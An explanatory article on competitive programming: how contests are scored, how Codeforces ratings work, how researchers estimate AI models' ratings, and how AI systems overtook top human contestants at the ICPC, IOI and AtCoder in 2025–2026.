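# Competitive programming as a contest between people and machines, and how human contests change once machines win

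## How does a programming contest work, and how are contestants rated?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit. Everyone in a contest gets the same problems at the same time, and a computer marks the answers and ranks the contestants. The oldest major event, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), dates back to 1970. Tens of thousands of people now compete online every weekend, according to *FAIR*, an interview and survey study of the field by Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026). Employers recruit from the top of the rankings. Over 2025 and 2026, AI laboratories' systems overtook the best human contestants at the main events, as chess engines had overtaken grandmasters a generation earlier. How much that result means depends on what the contests reward and what a contestant's rating measures.

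### From statement to verdict

A problem statement is usually about a page long. It describes the task, the input the program will receive and the output it must print, and it sets limits on input size, running time and memory. The contestant finds a method, codes it and submits the code to the online judge, a system that compiles the program and runs it on hidden tests. On Codeforces, the largest of the contest sites, a program passes a test under the rules posted by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, if it finishes without crashing, stays within the limits and prints the correct answer. A program that fails gets a short verdict, such as "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "runtime error". The contestant then looks for the mistake and submits again.

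Much of the difficulty comes from the time limit. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) discusses a good small example from a beginners' contest on the Japanese site AtCoder. The input is two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, with T no longer than S. The program must print the smallest number of digits one has to flip for T to appear somewhere inside S. If S = 00010 and T = 101, T can line up with three parts of S. It differs from the first, 000, in two digits, from the second, 001, in one, and from the third, 010, in all three, so the answer is 1.

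The obvious program slides T along S, counts the digits that differ at each position and keeps the smallest count. It is correct and finishes at once on short strings, but the strings can have a million digits each, and the program has three seconds to run. If S has a million digits and T half a million, there are about 500,000 positions with 500,000 comparisons at each, or 250 billion in total. At a billion simple steps a second, that takes more than four minutes, so the verdict is "time limit exceeded".

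A faster program comes from writing the count differently. Two digits disagree either because S has a 1 where T has a 0, or because S has a 0 where T has a 1. So the number of disagreements when T starts at place i is

sum over j of S[i+j] × (1 − T[j]), plus sum over j of (1 − S[i+j]) × T[j]

Both sums are convolutions, or sliding sums of products (reversing T first gives the standard form). A well-known algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes a convolution for every place at once. The work then grows like (n + m) × log(n + m) instead of n × m, where n and m are the lengths of the strings. Here that is about 30 million steps, times a modest constant, so the program passes.

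Zheng and colleagues class this problem as knowledge-heavy, since a contestant who already has the transform ready has little left to work out. Other problems depend on an observation. In one of their examples, about a two-player colouring game, the solution fits in twenty lines once the contestant notices that a certain table of values repeats every 34 entries.

### The main events

Contests with problems like these, which have exact answers and hidden tests, are called algorithm contests. The ICPC is the best-known algorithm contest for universities. Each team of three students shares one computer for five hours and faces ten or more problems. Under the ICPC rules for the 2026 World Finals, a program earns credit only if the judges accept it outright. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. Each solved problem adds to that total the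 minutes from the start of the contest to its acceptance, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt on it. A team that solves three problems at minutes 20, 70 and 200, with two rejected attempts on the second, has a total of 330 minutes. Rejected attempts on a problem the team never solves add no time. The first four teams win gold medals, the next six silver and the next ten bronze. In the 2026 season, 35,480 teams entered the regional contests to compete for places at a final that takes teams from up to 140 universities.

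The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, who compete alone. The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) allow each country up to four contestants, none older than twenty. They compete on two days, with five hours each day for three tasks worth 100 points each. The IOI rules for 2026 divide every task into subtasks with their own points. A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of the subtask's tests, so one failed test can lose all the points. A contestant's score for the task is the sum of their best results on each subtask across all submissions. A contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends up with 70. Wrong attempts carry no penalty, but contestants can make at most fifty submissions per task. The ICPC would reject the slow string-flipping program, but at the IOI it could well earn points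 on a subtask with short strings.

Codeforces holds its contests, called rounds, online, and most entrants compete from home. A round typically lasts two hours or a little more. A guide by the user djm03178 describes the two scoring systems used in rated rounds, which are those that change people's ratings. In the standard system, each problem's value falls as the round goes on. In a two-hour round, a 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute, and each wrong submission takes off another 50 points, though the value never drops below 30% of the starting value. Someone who solves it after half an hour, with one wrong attempt, gets 830 points.

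During such a round the judge runs only some of the tests, the "pretests", and runs the full set after the round ends, so a solution that passes the pretests can still fail. Contestants who lock a solution can no longer change it, but they may read rivals' code for that problem and submit an input meant to break it. A contestant earns 100 points for a successful "hack" and loses 50 for a failed one. Rounds for lower-rated entrants, and the site's "educational" rounds, follow ICPC-like rules with a penalty of 10 minutes instead of 20. Often a round affects the ratings only of people in a certain band. For example, awoo (2025) announced an educational round that limited rating changes to entrants below 2100.

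AtCoder runs algorithm contests too, including the beginners' contest with the string problem, and it also runs heuristic contests. A heuristic contest sets one optimisation problem, such as a routing or packing task far too large to search in full, and ranks programs by the quality of the answers they find. A perfect answer is out of reach, so there is always room for a better score. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* ran into a second day, with submissions closed overnight. Entrants could resubmit without penalty if they waited five minutes between attempts. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. For the final ranking, the rules call for running each person's last submission on inputs that weren't used for the provisional one, which limits the reward for tuning a program to those earlier inputs.

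### From a place in the table to a rating

A place in one contest depends on who else turned up. To compare people across contests, Codeforces uses a version of the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a number R, and the chance that A beats B depends on the gap between their two numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1600 and B is rated 1400. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so A's chance is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, and B's is about 0.24. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1 and a gap of 800 means 100 to 1. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any of the predictions, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the same pool.

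A chess game has two players but a Codeforces round has thousands, so *Open Codeforces Rating System* (Mirzayanov, 2015) treats a round as if every entrant had played every other and beaten those who finished below them. An entrant's expected place, or seed, is one plus the sum of every other entrant's probability of finishing above them.

For example, an entrant rated 1800 might face four others rated 2000, 1800, 1600 and 1400. Their chances of finishing above the first entrant are 0.76, 0.50, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1.59, so the first entrant's expected place is 2.59. If this entrant wins, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, √(2.59 × 1) = 1.61, and finds the rating that would make 1.61 the expected place. In this field that is about 2089. The entrant's rating moves halfway there, a gain of about 144 points. If the entrant came last instead, the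 target would be about 1552 and the loss about 124 points.

Contest points affect this calculation only by determining the order of finish. A favourite can finish near the top and still underperform. Before one 2015 round, the top-rated entrant, Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as "tourist", had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7, so second place would have counted as a slight underperformance.

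Codeforces makes two small corrections to the ratings after each round. The first subtracts the same amount from every contestant so that the total number of points in the system does not grow. The second, at most about 10 points per contestant, keeps the ratings of the strongest group from gradually rising. These were the formulas in November 2015, when Mirzayanov warned that Codeforces would probably adjust them from time to time.

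Mirzayanov explained in a later post that the system uses a rating of 1400 for a newcomer in its calculations but displays 0, and closes the gap with bonuses over the first six rounds. He hoped this would make people less tempted to abandon a disappointing account and start a new one. Ratings are calculated as if each account belonged to one person working unaided, so cheating distorts them.

Codeforces attaches a title and a colour to each band of ratings. Pan and colleagues list ten, shown here from the top down with the rating at which each one begins:

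| Title | Begins at |
|---|---|
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 |
| Grandmaster | 2400 |
| International Master | 2300 |
| Master | 2100 |
| Candidate Master | 1900 |
| Expert | 1600 |
| Specialist | 1400 |
| Pupil | 1200 |
| Newbie | no minimum |

When Korotkevich became the first person to reach a rating of 4000, Mirzayanov added an eleventh rank above these, temporarily named it "Tourist", and asked users to suggest a more neutral name.

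By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 3000 has odds of roughly 300 to 1 of finishing above a Candidate Master rated 2000. Problems are rated on the same scale. Zheng and colleagues explain that a problem is rated 3000 if a contestant with that rating has an even chance of solving it, and that more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve problems above that level. Sometimes nobody solves them during the live contest.

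The top contestants are rated well above 3000. In May 2026 the site's top ten, as shown beside the forum thread *Div 1+2+3 round for the first time in CF history*, ranged from 3345 to 3792. The user Benq was first, and Korotkevich was sixth at 3470. Someone who had just reached 3000 would finish above Benq about once in a hundred rounds.

### Why AI laboratories adopted the contests

Part of the attraction was that contests constantly produce new problems. A language model may have seen an old problem and its published solution in its training text, in which case a correct answer shows little about its ability. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, did markedly worse on Codeforces problems published after 2022, which suggests that it had partly memorised the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 contest problems for their test set, capturing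 each one before solutions or discussion had appeared online.

The marking also helps, because a hidden test suite gives the same verdict whoever wrote the program and can check thousands of attempts with little effort. The suites are fairly trustworthy, because expert testers at the major contests try to get faulty or slow solutions past them beforehand, and strengthen the tests until no known one passes.

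Contest problems also allow machines to be compared with people. A score of 70% on an ordinary benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do, whereas thousands of people with known ratings have attempted the same contest problems under the same limits. Pan and colleagues describe the Codeforces rating as the de facto gold standard for the coding ability of language models. However, a machine's rating is usually an estimate, and it can change considerably with the number of attempts the evaluators allow.

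## How is a machine given a rank among people?

Codeforces restricts the use of AI during its rounds, so a language model cannot build up a rating by entering one round after another, as people do. Occasionally, contest organisers let an AI system compete live. More often, evaluators run the system on a past contest under conditions similar to the original ones, then work out what place its score would have earned and what rating that place implies. Most published ratings of models come from this calculation, which researchers do in noticeably different ways.

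### Live entry through the official judge

OpenAI entered a language model named o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The model reasoned at length before it answered and had extra training on programming problems. A member of the IOI's technical committee hosted a portal through which OpenAI submitted programs under the same conditions as the contestants, including the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

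The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, far more than OpenAI could submit. To choose among them, OpenAI had the model write random test inputs, ran every candidate on them, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by how often their programs failed the generated tests and the public examples. OpenAI submitted programs from the top of this ranking, starting with the hardest subtasks. The system scored 213 out of 600 points, about the middle of the field.

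Entering a machine in a live contest removes several doubts about its rank. Nobody has published solutions to the problems yet, the official tests decide what is correct, and the contest's time limit applies. Live entry doesn't equalise hardware, since no human contestant can write 10,000 programs for a subtask. It also needs the organisers' consent and gives one result on one day, which is weak evidence for a rating.

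### Entry after the event

To simulate an entry, evaluators must settle how many tries the model gets, who tests its programs and what to charge it for time.

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 387 problems from 54 Codeforces rounds held between May and November 2024. Each model had eight tries per problem. A bot submitted the programs to Codeforces, so the site's own judge checked them against its hidden tests. Wrong tries before the first correct one incurred the usual penalty, but models lost no points for time, because Quan and colleagues assumed the models would answer within the first minute.

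OpenAI used twelve rounds from December 2023 to August 2024 to rate its later model o3. It ran the full tests on its own copy of the judge, and checked the copy by manually submitting solutions to the hardest problems. The model had ten tries per problem. To account for time, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, rated a small open model from the chip company Nvidia on 40 rounds from January to July 2025, again with eight tries. They followed the method of its predecessor, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which deals with an awkward point. The eight tries are independent, so they have no order, yet a contestant's penalty depends on how many wrong programs came before the first right one. If k of the eight are right and the order is random, the expected number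 of wrong ones before the first right one is

(8 − k) / (k + 1)

The scores Yang and colleagues list fit this formula. A 1,000-point problem that the model solves in seven of eight tries is worth 993.75 points, since the expected number of wrong submissions is 1/8 and each one deducts 50 points. If only one of eight tries is right, the expected number is 3.5 and the problem is worth 825 points.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, tested a system that uses a language model in a loop to plan, write and test solutions and try to break them. The system had one uninterrupted session of the official length for each of twelve Codeforces rounds, with no corrections by hand. A problem counted as solved only if the official judge accepted the program before time ran out.

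### Standings insertion

All this yields a score, which evaluators then insert into the official table. If m − 1 people finished above that score, the machine's place is m. The next step runs the Codeforces formula for an expected place in reverse. Evaluators look for the rating r at which the expected number of people finishing above the machine equals the number who actually did:

sum over human entrants i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R_i)/400)) = m − 1

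Here R_i is the rating of person i before the round. The left side falls steadily as r rises, so a computer can solve for r by repeatedly halving an interval.

Suppose a machine comes second in a round against three people rated 2000, 2400 and 2800. One person finished above it, so its performance rating for that round is the rating r at which the three people's chances of finishing above it add up to 1. At r = 2600 the chances are 0.03, 0.24 and 0.76, which add up to about 1.03. At r = 2620 they add up to about 0.985. The sum reaches 1 at about r = 2613.

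If the machine comes first, the right side is zero. Every term on the left is positive however large r is, so no finite rating solves the equation. This is a general property of Elo ratings. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a paper on programs that play StarCraft II, describes the rating of an agent that beats every reference opponent as ill defined: "one could say Elo is infinite". The paper's remedy is to add opponents, which is impossible once a contest has taken place.

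The four rating procedures deal with a first place differently.

Quan and colleagues print the equation with m on the right instead of m − 1, so first place requires a sum of 1 and has a finite rating. This lowers the rating for every other place. In the example above, second place requires a sum of 2, and the machine's rating drops from about 2613 to about 2187. In a field of thousands, the two versions nearly agree for a machine in hundredth place but still differ at the very top.

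Li and colleagues use m − 1 and state no rule for first place. They search for r in an interval such as −500 to 5000, so a win would push the search to the upper end and count as a rating of about 5000. Their final figure is an average over twelve rounds, so if a system averaged 2900 in eleven rounds and won the twelfth, the win would raise its average by 175 points, to 3075.

In Yang and colleagues' figures, placing higher stops raising the estimated rating beyond a certain point. Without tools, their model came 47th of 14,465 in one round, and its estimated rating was 2202. With a Python interpreter it came second in the same round, and the estimate was again 2202. The equation cannot give the same answer for two different places, so the calculation must include a ceiling, probably tied to the ratings of the people in the round.

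OpenAI avoids most of the difficulty by rating the model on all twelve rounds together. It looks for the single rating that makes the model's places in those rounds most probable, and weights the rounds so that large ones do not dominate. The rating can still be estimated if the model comes first in one round, as long as somebody beat it in another.

| | Rounds | Tries per problem | Charge for time | First place |
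|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* | 12, open to the top division | 10 | Median score of human solvers | One rating fitted to all rounds |
| Quan and colleagues | 54, without Div. 1 | 8 | None | Finite, since m replaces m − 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 40, mostly Div. 2 | 8 | None | Apparent ceiling |
| Li and colleagues | 12, Div. 2 and combined | Up to 8 repair rounds | Official contest window | Upper end of the search, about 5000 |

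Even a second-place finish can produce a misleading rating when the field is large and weak. If a machine finishes second against 10,000 people who are all rated 1500, each person's chance of beating it must be 1 in 10,000, and the equation gives the machine a rating of about 3100, though it has beaten nobody rated above 1500. The formula assumes 10,000 separate games, but there was only one contest on one set of problems, and a contestant who finds all of them easy beats everyone at once.

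### How many tries, and how much computing

A machine's score depends heavily on how many programs it may submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows this most clearly, because OpenAI rescored the same candidate programs from the 2024 IOI under different submission rules. Fifty submissions picked at random would have earned 156 points on average, against 213 for the fifty that the selection procedure chose. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The system had already written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure did not pick enough of them.

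At the ICPC World Finals, a rejected program only adds penalty minutes, which are used to break ties, so making many attempts is attractive. Yang and colleagues ran their model on the 2025 finals problems after the event. They generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them and submitted the rest. The model solved ten of the twelve problems, eight of them within 100 submissions, and Yang and colleagues count this as fourth place. That place could still stand under the rules, but no human team works like that. A team that solved a problem on its hundredth submission would get 1,980 penalty minutes for the 99 rejected ones, in a 300-minute contest. Yang and colleagues also ran the model on the 2025 IOI problems, allowing it fifty rounds of work for each subtask, whereas a contestant gets fifty submissions for a whole task.

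A tight limit on tries can also lower a machine's rating. In CodeElo, OpenAI's small model o1-mini solved 27% of the problems on the first try and 40% within eight. Quan and colleagues note that people on Codeforces may keep submitting as long as the problem is worth more than the penalty, so eight tries may understate a model slightly. They kept the number low to avoid flooding the site. Independent tries are also a disadvantage, because a person can use a "wrong answer" result to find the mistake. But OpenAI's ten tries were judged on the full tests, whereas a contestant sees only the pretest results during a round. OpenAI considers this a small advantage, since pretests in the top division are strong and the model usually needed few tries.

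Test-time compute, the computing power spent while solving, changes the rating even when the number of submissions stays fixed. On Codeforces problems, o1-ioi had an estimated rating of 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public examples raised the same model's rating to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. For o3, OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem and ranked them before submitting. On one problem rated 2600, six of the samples were correct. Ten submissions chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking placed a correct program second, so the problem counted as solved after one failed submission.

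Contest rules never had to limit how much thinking was allowed, because a person brings one brain and a few hours. A machine has no such natural limit. Yang and colleagues at least report how the score grows with the number of programs generated: 439 points on the IOI 2025 problems within 2,000 programs, and 508 within 5,000. A rating reported without a figure like this leaves out much of what produced it.

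### Problems the model has seen, and tests that let errors through

A simulated contest uses problems that are already public, so evaluators choose rounds held after a model's training data ends. OpenAI did this and also searched the training data for close matches to the test problems.

The Solvita evaluation is harder to trust on this point. Li and colleagues describe their rounds, Codeforces 952 to 963, as later than their models' training data. But the rounds date from mid-2024, since Round 942 took place in April 2024 and Round 969 in August 2024, while the models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. They also selected rounds with published official solutions. They report ratings of 3000 or more for the full system, and between 2700 and 2850 for the same models alone. Memorized solutions could have raised both figures, so the ratings are weak evidence of performance on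 new problems.

LiveCodeBench Pro offers a better control because Zheng and colleagues captured its problems before solutions appeared. Its makers keep adding problems, so evaluators can score a model on one quarter at a time. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues compared sixteen models and configurations on the 167 problems from the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 23.1% of the hard problems per try, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 7.7%, and the other fourteen solved none. All sixteen did worse on medium problems from the second quarter than on those from the first, but the scores can't show whether the earlier problems were more familiar or the later ones were just harder.

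Weak tests push a rating up by accepting wrong programs. Many older benchmarks use tests written for the purpose because the contest sites' own tests are hidden. Quan and colleagues cite figures suggesting that, of the solutions that pass the tests in one such benchmark, CodeContests, about 4% may still give wrong answers and about 42% may be too slow. They also found that 30 of a sample of 100 Codeforces problems accept more than one correct output and so need a special checking program, which the older benchmarks lacked. CodeElo avoids both the weak tests and the missing checkers by submitting programs to the real site.

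Official tests also miss some errors. Li and colleagues collected problems where their system rejected a program that the official judge had accepted. In 16% to 20% of these problems, depending on the model, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions failed the new tests and a manual check confirmed that the tests were valid. People benefit from these gaps too, so the effect on a comparison between people and machines is probably small.

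The programming language can lower a machine's rating. Every model that Quan and colleagues compared did better in C++ than in Python, because C++ programs run faster and the time limits are strict. Nearly all the models wrote Python when they could choose the language.

### The clock and the choice of rounds

In a standard round, a problem is worth fewer points each minute, so a person who takes an hour to solve a 1,000-point problem loses 240 points. Quan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues give the model the full starting points however long it takes, minus any penalty for wrong tries, so it ranks above every person who solved the same problems with as few errors. OpenAI more cautiously uses human median scores. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, scoring o3 by its real thinking time, with all problems attempted in parallel on a large cluster, would have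 produced a higher rating than the published 2724.

A model's rating can depend heavily on which rounds are used to measure it. Codeforces holds Div. 1 rounds for people rated 1900 or above, Div. 2 for those rated up to 2100, Div. 3 and Div. 4 for weaker entrants, and combined rounds for everyone. Quan and colleagues left out Div. 1 because most of their models could not solve even its easiest problems. In the other rounds, o1-mini's rating was 1197 in combined rounds, 1541 in Div. 2 and 1906 in Div. 3, and the published figure of 1578 blends these ratings.

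For a strong model, the bias can instead lower the rating. Of the 40 rounds that Yang and colleagues used, 29 were closed to the top division. Without tools, their model took first place in ten of those 29, yet its estimated ratings for the ten wins were between 2007 and 2260, presumably because of the ceiling. Averaging their published figures separately gives about 2150 for the 29 restricted rounds and about 2760 for the other eleven. The second figure is about 440 points above the headline rating of 2320, which is the plain average of all 40 rounds.

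Ratings from single rounds are also very noisy. In one combined round the model came fourth of about 11,000 without tools, which gave an estimated rating of 3830. With Python it missed one problem that it had solved before, came 55th and was rated 3008. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied from round to round with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and that averaging over 54 rounds reduced the uncertainty to about 50. OpenAI and Li and colleagues each used twelve rounds, so with the same variation their uncertainty would be roughly 90 to 140 points.

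## When did machines reach the top ranks in programming contests?

In September 2025, an AI system solved more problems than any human team at the ICPC World Finals. Over the next eleven months, AI systems also outscored the best human contestants in both AtCoder finals and on the problems of the 2026 IOI. In 2022, the strongest program for such problems had performed slightly worse than the median entrant on Codeforces.

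### 2022 to 2024: from the middle of Codeforces to the middle of the IOI

AlphaCode, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had an average rank in the top 54.3% in recent Codeforces contests, so a little over half of the entrants finished ahead of it. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, and a hand-designed procedure chose ten of them to submit. AlphaCode 2 kept this approach, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

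OpenAI made the next advance by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach its models to reason at length before they answer. It estimated Codeforces ratings of 808 (11th percentile) for GPT-4o, a model without this training, 1258 (62nd percentile) for o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 1673 (89th percentile) for o1.

OpenAI's entry in the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with further training on programming. It finished in the 49th percentile. About half of IOI contestants receive a medal, so it just missed a bronze.

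After the contest, OpenAI gave the same problems to its next model, o3, under the same submission limit. The model scored 395.64, enough for gold, with a much simpler selection method than o1-ioi's. Engineers generated about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the fifty that had taken the most computation to produce.

Testing programs on generated inputs had been part of the old procedure, and o3 did it unprompted. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small random inputs and compared their outputs. In the string-flipping problem, for instance, the obvious slow program could check the fast one.

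### Second place in a heuristic final

Heuristic contests reward trial and error, which a machine can do quickly. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reports that a person might revise a program a dozen times in a four-hour contest, whereas an AI system can make about 100 revisions. Sakana AI's system, ALE-Agent, also generated hundreds or thousands of candidate solutions. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts that described common optimisation techniques.

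AtCoder let ALE-Agent enter its regular heuristic contests in 2025 under the same rules as everyone else. It came 154th in one contest and 21st among more than 1,000 people in the next, on 18 May. It did worse on problems from two-week contests, and it sometimes exceeded the time limit repeatedly because it underestimated how long its code would take to run.

OpenAI's model faced stronger competitors that July in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where the finalists had ten hours to work on one optimisation problem. The contest was won by Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as "Psyho". According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), he beat eleven other people and the model, which had led for most of the day.

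Dębiak scored about 1.81 trillion points and the model about 1.65 trillion, a gap of roughly 9.5%, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The percentage is hard to interpret because each heuristic problem has its own formula for turning the quality of an answer into points. The model ran for the full ten hours without human help, and AtCoder provided identical hardware for everyone. Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, which allowed at most about 120 each, but the rule did not limit how many programs the model could write and discard in between.

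OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division that year. Understanding AI's explanation is that its models weren't yet good enough.

### Gold at the IOI and first place at the ICPC

OpenAI next competed at the 2025 IOI, where its system entered an online track with the same time limit and fifty-submission cap as the human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that it finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. A year earlier, OpenAI had trained a model specially for the event. This time it combined several general reasoning models, the best of which had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

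The ICPC World Finals followed on 4 September 2025 in Baku, where 139 teams had the usual five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part, separately from the teams.

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. It received them in the same PDF that the teams got and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Two models wrote solutions: GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an experimental model, which also chose what to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and the experimental model solved the twelfth. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the first submission was correct for eleven problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could compile and test their programs but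 had no internet access.

The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven problems. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows that it solved the last one in minute 298 of 300. The team made 21 submissions, while OpenAI's system solved twelve problems with 20. The system's eight rejected programs on its hardest problem would have added 160 penalty minutes, but this would not have affected its rank because no team solved as many problems.

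OpenAI's win did not depend on submitting large numbers of programs to the judge, unlike the later result of Nvidia's small model on the same problems. But the submission count excludes programs that OpenAI's models wrote and rejected themselves, so it shows how well the system chose which programs to submit and is a poor measure of how much computing it used.

Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competed remotely, started ten minutes after the teams, and solved ten problems. It solved eight in 45 minutes and the other two within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have placed it second, ahead of the University of Tokyo, the best of the teams that solved ten, with 1,116 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe several agents that each proposed a solution,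 ran code and tests in a terminal, and then improved their solutions by drawing on all the attempts.

The AI systems did not compete under exactly the same conditions as the human teams. Commenters under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings pointed to press wording that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and had used a special test environment connected to the local judge. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but its review did not cover the system that produced them.

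#### The problem no team solved

Gemini solved problem C in the first half hour, and no human team solved it. The task is to send liquid through a network of ducts so that every reservoir fills as soon as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings to choose from. The time depends on the reservoir that fills most slowly, so the aim is to make the smallest flow as large as possible.

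Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, or weight. Once the weights are fixed, the task is only to maximise the weighted total of the flows, which a standard technique, dynamic programming, can do. The minimax theorem connects this easier task to the original one. If f_i(x) is the flow into reservoir i under setting x, and the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1, then

max over x of (smallest f_i(x)) = min over w of (max over x of the sum of w_i × f_i(x))

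Suppose one setting gives two reservoirs flows of 4 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and the settings can be blended in any proportion. If the reservoirs have weights w and 1 − w, the settings have weighted totals of 1 + 3w and 3 − 2w. The larger total is smallest when the two are equal, at w = 0.4, where both are 2.2. A blend with 40% of the first setting gives both reservoirs a flow of 2.2, and no blend gives the worse-off reservoir more.

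The quantity on the right is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so a program can find its minimum by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum. Gemini nested several such searches to find all the weights.

Human teams solved the two problems that Gemini missed. Lin and Cheng note that the best human and AI solutions together would have covered all twelve.

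### A first win in a heuristic contest

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent finished first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. This was a regular four-hour online contest, so the field was large but less select than at the Tokyo final.

The problem involved machines that produce apples and machines that produce those machines. A program had to plan which ones to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. Programs usually refine such a plan by simulated annealing. The program makes a random change, keeps it if the plan improves, and sometimes accepts a worse plan, mostly early in the run, to avoid getting stuck. According to Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, the difficulty here is that small changes rarely lead from one overall investment strategy to a better one.

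The problem's setters expected contestants to compare many broad strategies first and then refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent instead rebuilt large parts of the plan in the middle of the annealing. It did this with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step, adjusted to give machines a value before they were running. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the agent took the lead with its first submission, after two hours. It then traded places with the eventual runner-up, yosupo, and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours.

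The agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the four hours, an average of about twenty a minute across both models. The total cost was about $1,300.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method seemed to need insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought people were better at that part, but he believed the agent had made up for it with an overwhelming number of trials and an annealing method he had not anticipated.

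ALE-Agent won one contest in the series, but its results across all the contests it had entered gave it a calculated rating of 2592, which would rank 66th among active users.

### Both AtCoder finals in 2026

OpenAI sponsored the 2026 World Tour Finals and returned for an exhibition match against the finalists in both divisions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) and the matching page for the heuristic contest each list a 600,000 yen "Humanity Prevails Award", on top of the one million yen first prize, for a winner who also beat the AI. Nobody won it, and the organisers instead gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

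The organisers of the two-day heuristic final had picked a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Dębiak told Understanding AI that he guessed people would have needed at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

The algorithm final came next, with twelve human finalists. It lasted seven hours, the length given in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), the page for the parallel contest that anyone could enter. The 2025 final had taken five hours. The five problems, A to E, were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Entrants learned during the contest whether a solution was right, and a wrong one added only five minutes to the time used to break ties.

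The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human score was 4,300. It names the runner-up as "tour1st", evidently Korotkevich. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) ranked him first among the finalists, with an AtCoder rating of 3797.

No person solved C or E, so the best human finalist's score of 4,300 must have come from A, B and D. Dębiak considered D and E unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards, so this finalist solved one of the two hardest problems. After two hours the machine had made several failed attempts at both, and no person had solved more than one problem. The machine solved D after about three hours and E later.

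The system solved problem C early, along with A and B, but none of the twelve finalists solved it in seven hours. This suggests that the order of difficulty was different for the machine. It doesn't prove that C was harder than D for people, because some finalists may have spent their time on D, which was worth 1,000 points more.

During the broadcast, Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, plus a small program that scaled up the computing used on each problem. He said it had no internet access and had usually solved every problem in earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. Six months before the final, he said, OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems.

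Dębiak observed that earlier models either found a solution quickly or got nowhere, while this one kept working on problem D for hours and eventually solved it.

### Above the top score at the 2026 IOI

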